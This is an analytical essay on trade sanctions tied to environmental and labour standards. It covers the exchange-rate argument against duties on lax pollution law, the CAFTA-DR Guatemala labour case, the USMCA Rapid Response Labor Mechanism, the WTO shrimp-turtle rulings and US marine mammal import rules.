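None of these disputes concerned environmental law, but the biodiesel ruling shows how hard it still is to classify a regulation as a financial contribution. Indonesia had taxed exports, and its taxes affected the price of an identifiable raw material. A government that leaves pollution unregulated has done less that could count as a financial contribution.

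### Benefit and specificity

Investigators would seldom doubt that a mill benefits from paying nothing to treat its waste, but the size of the benefit would be harder to measure. When a government lends money, they can compare its interest rate with what a bank would charge, much as the arbitrators did with the aircraft loans, but permission to pollute a river has no market price to use for comparison.

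Specificity is harder to assess, because a law can be general while its effects are not. If a country places no limits on factory waste, the law favours no industry by name, yet a steel mill saves a great deal and a shirt factory almost nothing. Current law partly allows for this, since investigators may consider whether certain firms receive a disproportionately large share of a subsidy that is open to all. The American draft borrowed this idea when it required an industry to benefit "disproportionately" before an importing country could charge a duty. But that condition appeared only in the draft's second paragraph, while the first declared the weak law itself to be a subsidy, whoever benefited.

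Requiring disproportionate benefit makes economic sense. If weak law lowers every industry's costs equally, most of the advantage over foreign competitors disappears once wages and the exchange rate adjust.

### The exchange-rate argument

In a hypothetical country, the peso trades at 10 to the dollar. The country exports steel that costs 5,000 pesos ($500) a tonne to make and shirts that cost 100 pesos ($10) each. The government then repeals its pollution rules, and every industry's costs fall by 5 percent. At the old exchange rate, a tonne of steel now costs $475 to make and a shirt $9.50.

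Foreign customers order more of both and need pesos to pay for them, which pushes the peso up. It keeps rising until the country's trade balance again matches what its residents want to lend to foreigners or borrow from them, which the repeal has not directly changed. When the peso reaches 9.5 to the dollar, a tonne of steel that costs 4,750 pesos sells for $500 again, and a shirt that costs 95 pesos sells for $10. Foreign steelmakers then compete against the same dollar price as before the repeal. They are at no disadvantage inside the country either, because a $500 tonne of imported steel now also costs 4,750 pesos.

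If the government fixes the exchange rate, rising wages can have the same effect. The mills and shirt factories compete for workers to fill their new orders, so pay goes up. If wages were half the original cost of steel, or 2,500 pesos a tonne, a 10 percent raise would add 250 pesos and bring the total back to 5,000. The country's workers would then have higher pay and dirtier rivers, and foreign competitors would be no worse off than before.

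Now suppose the repeal helps only steel. Steel accounts for a quarter of exporters' costs and becomes 20 percent cheaper to make, while shirts, which stand for all other exports, still cost the same. The average saving is still 5 percent. For simplicity, the peso again rises to 9.5 to the dollar, although the true figure would depend on how strongly buyers respond to prices.

| | Steel, per tonne | Shirt |
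|---|---|---|
| Before the repeal | $500 | $10.00 |
| Every industry saves 5 percent, old exchange rate | $475 | $9.50 |
| Every industry saves 5 percent, new exchange rate | $500 | $10.00 |
| Only steel saves, by 20 percent, new exchange rate | $421 | $10.53 |

Foreign steelmakers now have a grievance, because a rival's price has fallen by about 16 percent. But foreign shirt makers gain, because the stronger peso has made the country's shirts more expensive. The country's own shirt factories lose orders even though the rules that apply to them have not changed.

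In this example, a duty "equal to the benefit" can also overshoot. The steel mill saves 1,000 pesos a tonne, which is $105 at the new exchange rate. If one importing country adds a duty of that size, the steel costs $526 there, $26 more than before the repeal, because the exchange rate had already offset part of the saving. If every industry saves 5 percent, the mill saves 250 pesos, and a duty equal to that saving also adds $26, all of it protection because the exchange rate had already offset the whole advantage. An investigator who looked only at the mill's accounts would miss the exchange-rate offset. If so many importing countries charged the duty that demand for the peso fell, the currency would fall back and the overshoot would shrink.

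### Where the argument stops

The adjustment takes time, and a steel mill that closes while the peso is still low may not reopen when the peso rises. Governments can also delay the adjustment by buying foreign currency to hold down the value of their own. The argument applies only to the complaint about price. If the untreated waste flows into a neighbouring country, a stronger peso does not help the people who drink the water there.

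A more serious limitation is that real pollution rules rarely affect all industries equally. Treating waste costs a steel mill, a tannery or a chemical plant far more than it costs a software company, so even a law that is weak for everyone will usually produce something like the uneven case. This is the best argument for the American proposal, because the legal test of specificity can treat such a law as general even when its benefits are concentrated in a few polluting industries.

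How much this matters depends on how large the costs are. The US Office of Technology Assessment, in *Effects of Environmental Regulations on Trade and Competitiveness* (1992), reviewed the research and found mixed results. Some studies found no link between environmental regulation and trade, and others found a small or insignificant overall effect, but the effects were larger in sectors with high pollution-control costs, roughly as the two examples suggest. The office warned that the data were poor and that much of the evidence came from the 1970s, when fewer American industries faced strong foreign competition. That evidence is a weak basis for claims about industry today.

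In *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness* (1993), the legal scholar Richard Stewart argued that strict rules may harm a country's competitiveness, even though most studies had not established a strong causal link. He saw a particular danger for the United States, whose regulatory and legal system he considered unusually complex and costly. He nevertheless opposed special duties on goods from countries with weaker standards. Such duties cannot help a domestic steelmaker compete for customers abroad or stop a multinational company from moving its mill to another country. He preferred to cut needless costs from American regulation and negotiate partial harmonisation of standards between countries.

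Stewart also saw why that harmonisation would be difficult. Governments share an interest in common product rules, because a car that meets them can be sold everywhere. Different rules about factory waste do not stop anyone from trading, and a country with lenient rules may want to keep whatever advantage they bring. Compliance with waste rules is also harder to check, since inspectors can test a car at the border but would have to visit the factory to see how it handles waste.

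### How weak is too weak?

Any duty on weak environmental law needs a baseline, the level of protection below which a law counts as a subsidy. Suppose a filter that removes 90 percent of a steel mill's pollution costs 250 pesos per tonne of steel, and one that removes 99 percent costs 1,000 pesos. A mill with no filter has received a subsidy of 250 pesos per tonne if the baseline is 90 percent removal, and 1,000 pesos if it is 99 percent. The American draft referred to "fundamental standards" but did not define them.

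If an importing country used its own law as the baseline, it would treat every country with laxer rules as subsidising its industry, and it could raise its duties simply by tightening its own law. This baseline would also ignore good reasons for standards to differ. Environments differ in how much pollution they can absorb, for example, so waste that a fast river dilutes might ruin a small lake. Stewart puts this first in his list of reasons why standards differ, although the list also includes political failure and harm that falls on other countries.

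Comparing standards directly can be misleading, as a lobster dispute described by the Office of Technology Assessment shows. The United States and Canada both set a minimum size so that lobsters could reproduce before being caught. Canada's minimum was smaller because lobsters in its waters matured at a smaller size. Both laws gave lobsters the same chance to breed, although Canada's would have looked weaker to anyone who compared only the minimums. The United States still banned the smaller Canadian lobsters, and a panel under the two countries' trade agreement upheld the ban.

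The preamble to the American draft pointed towards a different baseline, in which producers bear the full cost of the damage they cause. Economists would probably prefer this answer in principle, but someone would have to price the damage from each mill. A charge on embedded carbon is easier to set, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm to the climate wherever a factory emits it.

Many trade agreements avoid the problem by using each country's own past as the baseline. Under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), for example, a party may not weaken its environmental laws to attract trade or investment. Cima and Mbengue point out that this rule lets each country choose its own level of protection, whereas the 2020 proposal would have required deciding what level is acceptable and who makes that decision. The weakness of the USMCA rule is that it does not constrain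 a country that has never regulated its steel mills, yet a country with strict rules can break it by relaxing them, even if they remain stricter than its neighbour's.

Under the 2020 draft, the importing country's own officials would in practice have made the first judgement, since they conduct countervailing duty investigations. The exporting country could have challenged their findings at the WTO, but the United States had already disabled the Appellate Body. Cima and Mbengue ask whether the proposal had a genuine environmental purpose or was a way to give American industry more protection. The text is consistent with either motive, and a duty could serve both.

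Lester doubted that the proposal would have served American interests, and suspected that there were more effective ways than tariffs to protect the environment. Developing countries may have been the intended target, he wrote, but the United States does not have the highest level of environmental regulation either, and Europeans and others could have used the rule against American goods, especially farm products. In 1993 Stewart had described American environmental requirements as among the most stringent in the world, but a country with strict rules for factories can still have lax rules for farms. The United States might therefore have charged a duty on another country's steel while that country charged one on American maize. Neither operative paragraph required a country to meet the threshold itself before penalising others for falling short.

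## Failure to enforce labour law: the United States against Guatemala

The American proposal of 2020 depended on a common threshold for environmental law, which WTO members never adopted. The free-trade agreement between the United States, the Dominican Republic and five Central American countries (CAFTA-DR) needs no common threshold for labour because it holds each country to its own law. In 2011 the United States accused Guatemala of failing to enforce its labour law. The United States proved that Guatemalan courts had failed 74 workers, but it lost the case because it could not prove enough about the effect of these failures on trade.

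### A duty to enforce one's own law

Under Article 16.2.1(a) of CAFTA-DR, a party "shall not fail to effectively enforce its labor laws". A failure breaches the article only if it is part of a "sustained or recurring course of action or inaction" and happens "in a manner affecting trade" among the member countries. The next paragraph leaves governments some discretion. For example, a labour ministry with few inspectors may send them to mines before offices if it does so in good faith.

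Trade agreement duties to enforce domestic labour law go back to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of the early 1990s. According to Meyer's *Free Trade, Fair Trade, and Selective Enforcement* (2018), critics feared that companies would move to countries with lower standards and that governments would then lower their own to keep jobs. The three NAFTA governments responded by promising to enforce their existing labour and environmental laws, and similar promises soon became standard in trade agreements.

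Requiring a country to enforce its own labour law addressed a common complaint about Mexico, that its law protected workers but officials did not apply it. It also spared negotiators an argument over how strict the law should be. A government accused of a breach cannot easily object that foreigners imposed the standard, since its own legislature wrote it.

Like the USMCA's rule against weakening environmental law, this duty binds a country with demanding laws more tightly than one with few. Guatemala's labour code is demanding, and a weaker one would have given the United States fewer grounds for complaint. Once workers have asked to bargain collectively, their employer needs a court's permission to dismiss them. If the employer dismisses them without it, a judge has 24 hours from receiving a complaint to order their reinstatement, and must appoint a court employee to carry out the order.

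### The case against Guatemala

In 2008 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions, and a group of Guatemalan unions filed a complaint with the US government, according to the International Labor Rights Forum's *Labor Experts Censure “Wrong Turn” in CAFTA Arbitration Decision* (2018). The United States asked for an arbitral panel in August 2011. This was the first labour case it had taken to dispute settlement under a trade agreement, according to the Forum's *Wrong Turn for Workers’ Rights*. The two governments signed an enforcement plan in April 2013, but Guatemala did not carry out key parts of it, and the United States restarted the case in September 2014. The panel issued its final report in June 2017.

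The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel's *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017) describes eight employers that dismissed workers who were trying to organise or bargain collectively. Courts found the dismissals unlawful and ordered the employers to reinstate and compensate the workers, but did not enforce the orders. The delays lasted from about three and a half months to six years. Four of the employers loaded and unloaded ships at the port of Quetzal. Three others, Avandia, Fribo and Alianza, made clothes, and the last, Solesa, ran a rubber plantation.

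The United States also complained about labour inspectors, alleging for instance that some had refused to visit a workplace unless the workers paid the inspectors' travel expenses. The panel found too few proven failures of inspection to amount to a course of action or inaction. It found the court orders harder to decide, and assumed for the sake of argument that the failures to enforce them did form such a course. The outcome then depended on whether those failures had affected trade.

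### "In a manner affecting trade"

Guatemala argued that the United States had to show a change in prices or trade flows. The United States argued that a failure to enforce labour law necessarily altered the conditions of competition if it lowered an exporter's labour costs. The panel took a position between them, holding that a failure affects trade if it gives "some competitive advantage" to an employer that exports to another party or competes with imports from one. This advantage belongs to particular firms, unlike the general advantage from economy-wide laxity, which an exchange rate can offset.

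The complainant does not have to prove that prices fell, because an employer may keep the saving as profit. It also does not have to put an exact figure on the advantage. But the panel wanted evidence of the saving's scale, because some savings are too small or too brief to matter.

Because the port companies did not compete with foreign ports, the United States argued that their savings had made shipping cheaper for Guatemalan exporters. It offered no evidence that the companies had passed any savings on to exporters, or of how much exporters spent on loading. It also had no proof that Solesa sold rubber to another CAFTA-DR country, and could prove only two unlawful dismissals at Solesa.

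The clothing manufacturers did export to the United States, but at Alianza the United States proved only one of the 33 dismissals it alleged. Fribo reinstated 15 workers about three months after the court's order, and the panel had no testimony about how the delay affected their union.

Avandia, by contrast, dismissed all nine members of a new union's provisional executive committee in November 2006. A court ordered their reinstatement eight days later, but after nine months seven had still not been reinstated and two had returned to lesser positions. The panel inferred that this had removed the risk of a union for a substantial time and given Avandia an advantage.

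The United States had therefore proved an effect on trade at only one employer, and a single failure was not a course of action or inaction. The eight failures together might have been one, but seven had no proven effect on trade. The same failures had to meet both tests, so Guatemala had not breached the agreement. The panel accepted that a pattern of failures might affect trade if employers knew about it and came to expect that they would go unpunished, but it saw no evidence of that.

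Three labour-law experts, writing for the International Labor Rights Forum, concluded that the panel "got it wrong". The test favours the defendant, because much of the relevant evidence is in company accounts, which the panel had no power to demand. But the panel also said that testimony from union organisers could have helped, and the United States supplied none about the effects of the dismissals at the clothing factories. The United States might have won under the same test with better evidence.

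The clause was also a poor fit for the unions' grievance. Dismissing someone for joining a union is wrong whether or not it makes shirts cheaper, but the agreement offered a remedy only if the dismissal also gave the employer a competitive advantage.

### Selective enforcement of trade law

The duty to enforce labour law in CAFTA-DR is meant to stop governments from sparing their own producers the cost of compliance. Meyer argues that such provisions overlook another kind of selective enforcement, in which governments choose which foreign practices to challenge under trade law. He defines enforcement as selective if it systematically targets some producers but not competitors that benefit from the same allegedly unlawful conduct.

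His evidence comes from energy and fisheries. Governments gave fossil fuels about $934 billion in financial support in 2014, roughly seven times what they gave renewable energy. Yet between 2008 and 2018 they brought more than 20 trade investigations and WTO challenges against support for renewables, while no WTO member had ever directly challenged support for a domestic fossil fuel industry. He found that governments similarly targeted farmed fish but not wild fish.

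Meyer treats this as an implicit subsidy for the untargeted product. A solar manufacturer whose government defends a WTO case may lose government support, face higher duties abroad and pay more for capital, while a coal company bears none of these costs. He proposes that in every dispute the WTO identify competing products that appear to benefit from the same conduct.

Some of the fossil fuel support in Meyer's figures may not have been open to challenge. He mostly uses "subsidy" in its everyday sense, which is broader than the WTO's definition, and cheap fuel for every consumer might fail the specificity test. He measured the enforcement of trade law, so his data cannot show whether bans on selective enforcement have improved labour conditions. They do show why like treatment depends partly on which cases a government chooses to bring.

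### From countries to factories

The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA in July 2020, changed what a complainant must prove. Its labour chapter still requires an effect on trade or investment, but footnotes define that effect broadly and require a panel to presume it unless the defending country proves otherwise. A failure to enforce labour law qualifies if it involves a company or industry whose goods cross a border between the parties or compete with another party's goods. This definition is close to the reading that the United States failed to establish against Guatemala. The failures at Avandia, Fribo and Alianza would all have qualified because the companies exported to the United States.

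Some members of Congress still doubted that disputes between governments would be enough to secure compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026). Their doubts led to the Facility-Specific Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, which deals with one workplace at a time and covers only the rights to organise and bargain collectively.

ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a tracker kept by a trade compliance association, shows the usual steps in a case at Akwel Juárez, a factory in Ciudad Juárez. A union petitioned the US government on 24 October 2024. An American committee checks such petitions for credible evidence that an employer has denied workers their rights, and on 22 November the United States asked Mexico to review the case. Mexico has ten days to agree to a review and 45 days from the request to finish it. On 6 January 2025 Mexico found that workers had been denied their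 rights, and the two governments agreed on a plan. The company reinstated three workers with back pay, paid severance to six and trained its staff on neutrality towards unions. The United States closed the case in September 2026.

While a case is open, the United States can suspend "liquidation" of the factory's goods, which means customs officials do not settle the final duty. The goods still enter, but the importer may owe more later. If a panel finds a denial of rights, the United States can withdraw the factory's tariff preferences or impose penalties on its goods. Other Mexican exporters are unaffected, so the sanction is much better targeted than a tariff on the whole country. The suspension is also easy to lift, since customs officials resume liquidation once the factory has fixed the problem.

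The first step, however, comes before anyone has proved the allegation. In November 2026, the United States suspended liquidation for MadoBox, which makes boxes for avocado exporters. The company says it dismissed workers because avocado shipments had fallen, according to The Rio Times' *Mexican Box Maker Blames Layoffs on Avocados* (2026).

### Unequal reach

Under the USMCA's Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, the United States can bring a claim about any covered facility in Mexico. ICPA explains that Mexico can bring one about an American facility only if the facility is under an enforced order of the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects union rights in most private companies. A similar condition applies to claims about Canadian facilities, and the mechanism does not operate between Canada and the United States. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism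 in Mexico* (2026) describes the United States and Canada as not subject to the mechanism. That slightly overstates the legal position, but every case so far has concerned a workplace in Mexico.

Mexico can therefore complain only after American authorities have acted against an American employer, while the United States can act on a union's petition without waiting for a Mexican ruling. Read literally, the condition would even bar a complaint about an American order that nobody enforced, and unenforced orders were the problem in Guatemala. A Mexican finding that no rights were denied does not necessarily end a case either. In January 2026 Mexico made such a finding about Corporación de Occidente, a tyre manufacturer, but it later agreed to a plan that offered 12 dismissed workers reinstatement or severance.

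Mexico has a particular problem with unions that employers control, and the mechanism supports labour reforms that Mexico began in 2019. These are good reasons to expect more cases there, but they do not justify a different rule for American factories. An equal rule would place little burden on the United States if those factories respect the same rights. CAFTA-DR was fairer in this respect, because Guatemala could have brought the same claim against the United States.

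Canadian and Mexican unions want the mechanism to apply fully to all three countries and to cover child labour, forced labour, discrimination and workplace safety, according to the Trade Justice Network's *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections* (2026).

### The record to late 2026

The United States had counted 51 cases by 28 October 2026, 20 of them since January 2025, according to Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026). A case against MadoBox followed, then one on 19 November against Polygroup Industrias, which makes Christmas decorations and swimming pools (El Economista's *EU activa el Mecanismo Laboral de Respuesta Rápida del T-MEC contra Polygroup* (2026)).

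Few cases reach a panel decision. Panels found a denial of rights at Atento Servicios, a call centre, in August 2025 and a severe denial at the Camino Rojo mine in March 2026, after visiting the site. In the San Martín case, a panel decided it had no jurisdiction. The United States requested three more panels in December 2024, over Pirelli, Bader and Industrias Tecnos. ICPA had found no final result in any of the three by October 2026. The two governments then halted the Tecnos panel with a memorandum of understanding (El Economista, *Frenan panel laboral del T-MEC tras acuerdo entre México y Estados Unidos*, 2026).

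The two governments report different results. By July 2025 the United States had reported resolutions at 26 facilities, which benefited nearly 45,000 workers and secured more than $6 million in back pay and benefits. By November 2026 Mexico's labour ministry had reported completed remediation plans in only four of 52 cases, according to El Economista's *Concluye plan de reparación en 4 de 52 casos del T-MEC* (2026). Part of the gap arises because the governments count different things. They had agreed on only 14 formal plans by October 2026, so many of the resolutions the United States reported must have come without one.

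*From Linkages to Disconnects*, a 2026 journal article, credits the mechanism with significant improvements in Mexican labour conditions. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins*, Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers sees some local effects but no significant change for the Mexican working class. Both could be right, since a union can win at dozens of factories without changing wages across a country.

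The mechanism also serves the complaint about price. About half the cases involve the car industry, although unions' petitions partly determine which factories the United States pursues. In September 2026, the United States filed a case against Yokohama's Mexican tyre factory and linked the case to the closure of the company's plant in Salem, Virginia, and the loss of nearly 600 American jobs.

### The 2026 joint review

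The three governments met on 1 July 2026 for the review that the USMCA requires after six years. The United States declined to extend the agreement, which triggered annual reviews, as White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) explains. The agreement will expire in 2036 unless all three agree to extend it.

Labour became a formal topic in talks between the United States and Mexico that month, as the United States was adding forced-labour tariffs on 60 economies. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, told senators that labour questions would probably need more work in 2027, possibly with Congress. The next round of talks was then postponed until after the US elections in November. N+'s *T-MEC Sigue Vigente y Aún Es Pronto para Prever Cambios en Aranceles* (2026) reports that Marcelo Ebrard, Mexico's economy secretary, said that month that the review might add something to the agreement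 but had not yet done so.

The talks were still open on 27 November (The Rio Times, *Mexico Says 90 US Trade Disputes Are Settled*, 2026), and the mechanism's unequal terms remained in force. In early December, Mexican employers and union leaders jointly called for strict rules of evidence and a three-country review of the mechanism, according to El Economista's *Patrones y sindicatos urgen una revisión trilateral para el Mecanismo Laboral* (2026).

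## Shrimp, turtles and the certification of whole countries

Unlike the United States in its case against Guatemala, a government that defends an import ban under Article XX of the GATT does not have to prove a competitive advantage. The leading case on this defence is about shrimp and followed two failed attempts to defend a ban on tuna.

### The tuna–dolphin panels

In the eastern Pacific, yellowfin tuna often swim beneath dolphins. Fishing crews used the dolphins to find the tuna and set their nets around both, which drowned many dolphins. Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act, the United States banned yellowfin tuna from countries whose fleets killed dolphins at more than 1.25 times the American rate. GATT panels ruled against the United States in 1991, on a complaint by Mexico, and in 1994, on a complaint by the European Communities and the Netherlands.

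The panels reasoned that tuna is the same product however a crew catches it, so the United States could not defend the ban as an ordinary product rule. They also rejected the Article XX defence. The 1991 panel thought the exceptions did not cover animals outside the importing country's jurisdiction, and the 1994 panel thought they did not cover a measure that works only by forcing other countries to change their policies. GATT members adopted neither report, but together they suggested that a ban based on a process standard could hardly ever be lawful.

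The 1991 panel also objected that Mexico could not know in advance what limit it had to meet, because the limit depended on how many dolphins American boats killed in the same period. The same objection applies to any sanction whose standard can change while a country is trying to meet it.

### The shrimp statute

Shrimp trawlers can drown sea turtles. In 1987 the United States required its own trawlers to either limit how long they towed their nets or fit turtle excluder devices (TEDs) in areas where many turtles died. TEDs are grids that let turtles escape through an opening in the net. In 1989 Congress passed Section 609, which banned imports of shrimp caught with technology that may harm sea turtles, except from countries that the State Department certified.

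A country could be certified if its shrimp fishing posed no threat to turtles, for example because its fishers used only artisanal methods. Otherwise it had to show that its regulatory programme and its rate of accidental turtle capture were comparable to those of the United States. This is jurisdictional certification, in which officials judge a whole country's regulation rather than individual firms or products. One proposal would use the same method to judge countries' oversight of AI.

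The State Department at first applied the law to only 14 countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic and gave them three years to require TEDs. In December 1995 the US Court of International Trade, which hears challenges to federal import decisions, held that the law had no geographical limit. It ordered the department to apply the ban worldwide by 1 May 1996. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand then complained to the WTO.

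The panel found that the ban broke Article XI of the GATT, which generally prohibits import bans and quotas, and that Article XX did not excuse it. Its main reason was that if one member could make access to its market depend on exporters' policies, every member could, and their demands might conflict. A shrimp exporter might have to satisfy one importing country that required TEDs, another that required closed seasons and a third that allowed neither. The panel concluded that such conflicts would soon end the multilateral trading system.

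In October 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument. It reasoned that most of the exceptions in Article XX would be useless if a member could never make access to its market depend on another country's policies. It accepted that preserving the trading system is a basic premise of WTO law, but held that this is not a legal test for a particular measure. This reading of the treaty is convincing, but it does not address the panel's practical worry about conflicting demands. The Appellate Body only partly dealt with that worry later, when it decided what an importing country may demand.

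### The two-step test

The Appellate Body held that a government relying on Article XX must first show that its measure falls within a listed exception, and then that it applies the measure fairly. The second requirement comes from the article's opening clause, which lawyers call the chapeau. It forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination "between countries where the same conditions prevail".

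The United States relied mainly on exception (g), for measures "relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources". The complaining countries argued that the phrase meant minerals, since animals reproduce. The Appellate Body replied that a species can reproduce and still die out. It interpreted the 1940s wording in light of modern concern for the environment, and noted that a treaty on wildlife trade listed all seven species of sea turtle as threatened.

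The ban also had to relate to conservation. The Appellate Body found a close and real connection between the ban and protecting turtles, because trawling was a significant cause of turtle deaths, TEDs worked when properly installed, and Section 609 exempted shrimp whose capture did not endanger turtles, such as farmed shrimp. Exception (g) also requires a government to restrict domestic production or consumption. The United States met this requirement because it made its own trawlers use TEDs and could fine them or seize their catch if they did not.

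The tuna panel of 1991 had refused to let a country protect animals beyond its jurisdiction. The Appellate Body expressly declined to say whether exception (g) has a territorial limit. It found a sufficient link to the United States because all five turtle species in the case occur in American waters, although not every population visits those waters.

### Unfair application

The ban therefore passed the first step. At the second, the United States argued that conservation itself justified treating countries differently, since some used TEDs and others did not. The Appellate Body rejected this argument because it had already considered the ban's purpose in deciding that the ban fell within an exception. The second step, under the opening clause, concerns how a government applies a measure, and the Appellate Body found several faults in how the United States had applied the ban.

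The statute asked for a comparable programme, but in practice American officials accepted only a TED requirement like the American one, with the same narrow exceptions. They did not consider whether that requirement suited a country's waters or whether the country protected turtles in some other way. They even refused shrimp caught with approved TEDs if it came from an uncertified country. The Appellate Body found this refusal hard to reconcile with protecting turtles, and suspected that the real aim was to make other governments copy American regulation.

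The United States had also negotiated seriously with some countries but not others. It concluded a convention on sea turtles with countries in the Americas in 1996, but did not propose an agreement to any of the four complainants until after the ban had taken effect. Section 609 had required the State Department to start negotiating as soon as possible.

The time allowed for compliance was just as unequal. The 14 Caribbean and Atlantic countries had three years, while the rest had four months from the court's order. The United States explained that TED technology had improved, but a government still needed time to pass rules and enforce them on hundreds or thousands of boats. American officials had also worked much harder to transfer the technology to the 14. An American court had set the short deadline, but the Appellate Body held that a state is responsible for its courts as well as its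 ministries.

Finally, a country that applied for certification got no formal hearing and no chance to answer objections. If officials refused, they did not notify the country or explain why, and it could not appeal. It learned of the refusal when its name did not appear on the published list.

### "Comparable in effectiveness"

The United States kept the statute and the ban, but in July 1999 it issued new guidelines. A country could now qualify without TEDs if it showed that it enforced a programme "comparably effective" in protecting turtles from shrimp trawling. Officials had to take account of differences in fishing conditions. If a country seemed likely to fail, they would explain why, suggest how it could qualify and invite it to send more information.

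The United States also joined talks on turtles in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia, which produced a memorandum of understanding in 2000. It had wanted a binding treaty, but several other governments did not.

Malaysia took the case back to the WTO, arguing that the United States should have concluded an agreement before banning imports. Otherwise, it said, any member could offer to negotiate over its own standard and impose that standard when the talks failed. In October 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body answered that such a rule would give every country in the talks a veto. The United States had to make comparable efforts to reach agreement with each group of countries, but it did not have to succeed with each. Malaysia's fear is still reasonable, because however politely a government with a large market negotiates, the other countries know it will ban their imports if they refuse.

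The Appellate Body held that an importing country may require a programme "comparable in effectiveness" to its own. This gives an exporting country enough freedom to choose rules that suit its waters. It also reduces the danger of conflicting demands, because one effective programme can satisfy several importers if they agree on how many turtles it must save. Malaysia objected that the guidelines ignored its circumstances, since its boats caught shrimp while trawling for fish. The Appellate Body replied that the guidelines allowed officials to consider this, but Malaysia had never applied for certification.

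The ban was therefore lawful, on the condition that the United States kept making serious efforts to reach an agreement.

### Requirements for a country-wide ban

The two rulings support a list of requirements for any ban that depends on certifying countries. The list is partly an inference, because the Appellate Body judged several of the faults by their cumulative effect and did not decide whether each alone would have been enough to rule against the ban.

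| Requirement | Closest reciprocity condition |
|---|---|
| The ban serves a purpose listed in Article XX and fits it closely | None |
| A government that claims the conservation exception also restricts its own producers | Own compliance |
| Officials accept different programmes that achieve comparable results | Like treatment |
| Exporting countries get comparable negotiations, time and technical help | Like treatment |
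| Officials give reasons for a refusal and consider new evidence | Release |

The table omits equal availability, which plainly held in this case because any country can let its trawlers fish without TEDs, and doing so is cheaper than regulating them. Even so, countries were not equally able to protect turtles by May 1996. The requirement of comparable time and help addresses that inequality, which the four conditions do not mention separately.

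Requiring a country to comply with the standard it imposes on others would be stricter than exception (g). The Appellate Body was satisfied by American rules, penalties and some seizures, and did not require figures on how many American trawlers obeyed. The requirement to restrict domestic producers also appears only in exception (g), not in the exception for human, animal and plant health. But a government that exempts its own producers from a health measure could still violate the opening clause, which also covers discrimination between the importing country and an exporting one.

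Under the rulings, officials deciding whether to treat two countries alike must compare how well each protects turtles. Suppose that neither of two countries requires TEDs, but one closes its fishing grounds whenever turtles are present. Banning shrimp from both would be unfair, even though their laws on fishing gear are identical, because only one of them protects turtles.

The release condition depends on procedure more than its definition suggests. Under the 1996 guidelines, the ban would in theory have ended when a country complied, but a government that was given no reasons for being denied certification could only guess what it still had to do.

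### Marine mammal import rules since 2026

Since 1 January 2026 the United States has applied a similar test to fish imports in general under the Marine Mammal Protection Act, the law behind the tuna ban. The Act also prohibits imports of fish caught with technology that kills or seriously injures marine mammals "in excess of United States standards". The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), also called NOAA Fisheries, spent years deciding how to enforce that prohibition.

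Cole (2025), in *Issuance of Marine Mammal Protection Act (MMPA) Comparability Findings*, traces the rules to a 2008 petition about swordfish by two conservation groups. American commercial fishers supported the petition because they wanted foreign fleets held to the same standards as they were, so the complaint about price was present from the beginning. NMFS issued a general rule in 2016 with a five-year exemption, which it extended three times. It committed to a final timetable in January 2025, when it settled a lawsuit by environmental groups.

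The agency judges individual fisheries rather than whole countries. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2025), it classes about 1,100 foreign fisheries as "exempt" because they have at most a remote likelihood of catching marine mammals. It classes the other 1,400 or so as "export" fisheries, because the likelihood is higher or the agency has too little information to tell.

For both classes, a government must show that it prohibits the intentional killing or serious injury of marine mammals during fishing, or can reliably certify that its exports do not involve either. For an export fishery, it must also show that its programme for limiting accidental deaths is "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one, the phrase the Appellate Body accepted in 2001. The agency looked mainly at the gear and the animals it might catch. It was most concerned about high-risk gear such as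 gillnets, used without protective measures in waters with small or quickly declining populations, or where fishing already killed more animals than a population could sustain.

Many governments had never counted the dolphins or whales in their waters. Cole explains that NMFS built a table of published population data that these governments could use to fill in their applications. The agency also sent provisional refusals with reasons, mostly in December 2024 and January 2025. Governments could respond before it decided, an opportunity that countries facing the shrimp ban in 1996 did not have.

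NMFS assessed about 2,500 fisheries in 135 nations and refused 240, roughly one in ten, across 46 nations, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Marine Mammal Protection Act Comparability Finding Determinations for Harvesting Nations*. It approved every fishery in 89 nations, some in 34, and none in the other 12, four of which (Benin, Haiti, Iran and Venezuela) had not applied.

A nation with a refused fishery can still export from its approved ones, which makes the sanction much narrower than the original shrimp ban. But under a notice from NMFS, customs officials will refuse certain products from such a nation unless they come with a signed certificate, so the approved fisheries have extra paperwork because of the refused one.

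The findings last until the end of 2029, but a government may reapply at any time. In March 2026 the agency lifted its bans on fisheries in New Caledonia, Grenada and Ireland after finding that they had corrected the faults (Federal Register, 2026). It did the same for Suriname in June. This is good evidence that the release condition works in practice, at least for countries with few refused fisheries.

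### Challenges from importers and conservationists

American importers sued in October 2025 over bans on swimming crab from Indonesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Vietnam. They claimed that the bans could remove nearly 90 percent of the blue swimming crab on the American market. According to WBOC's *Eastern Shore seafood companies say potential crab import bans could threaten jobs*, they also argued that the agency should have assessed whether marine mammals were safe, not whether the countries had American-style regulation. The Appellate Body had found much the same fault in the shrimp ban.

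The Court of International Trade suspended the crab bans while the agency reconsidered. WBOC's *NOAA lifts crab import bans from key countries* reports that in May 2026, after receiving more information, NMFS approved the crab fisheries of Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Vietnam, which it had first refused, but again refused those of the Philippines. The reversals do not prove that the importers were right about the agency's method, since the new information may have been enough to change the result.

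Conservationists complain that the agency is too lenient. Critically endangered Māui dolphins live only off New Zealand, where set nets and trawls can catch them. In 2022 the court temporarily banned fish imports from two fisheries in the dolphins' range, and in 2024 the agency found New Zealand's protection adequate and lifted the ban. A New Zealand charity with one part-time employee challenged that decision and won in August 2025, according to Radio New Zealand's *Small NZ charity takes big swing at US government* (2026). The judge called the agency's seven-page memorandum "cursory" and said it cited little evidence. Days later the agency reapproved the fisheries, and the charity sued again.

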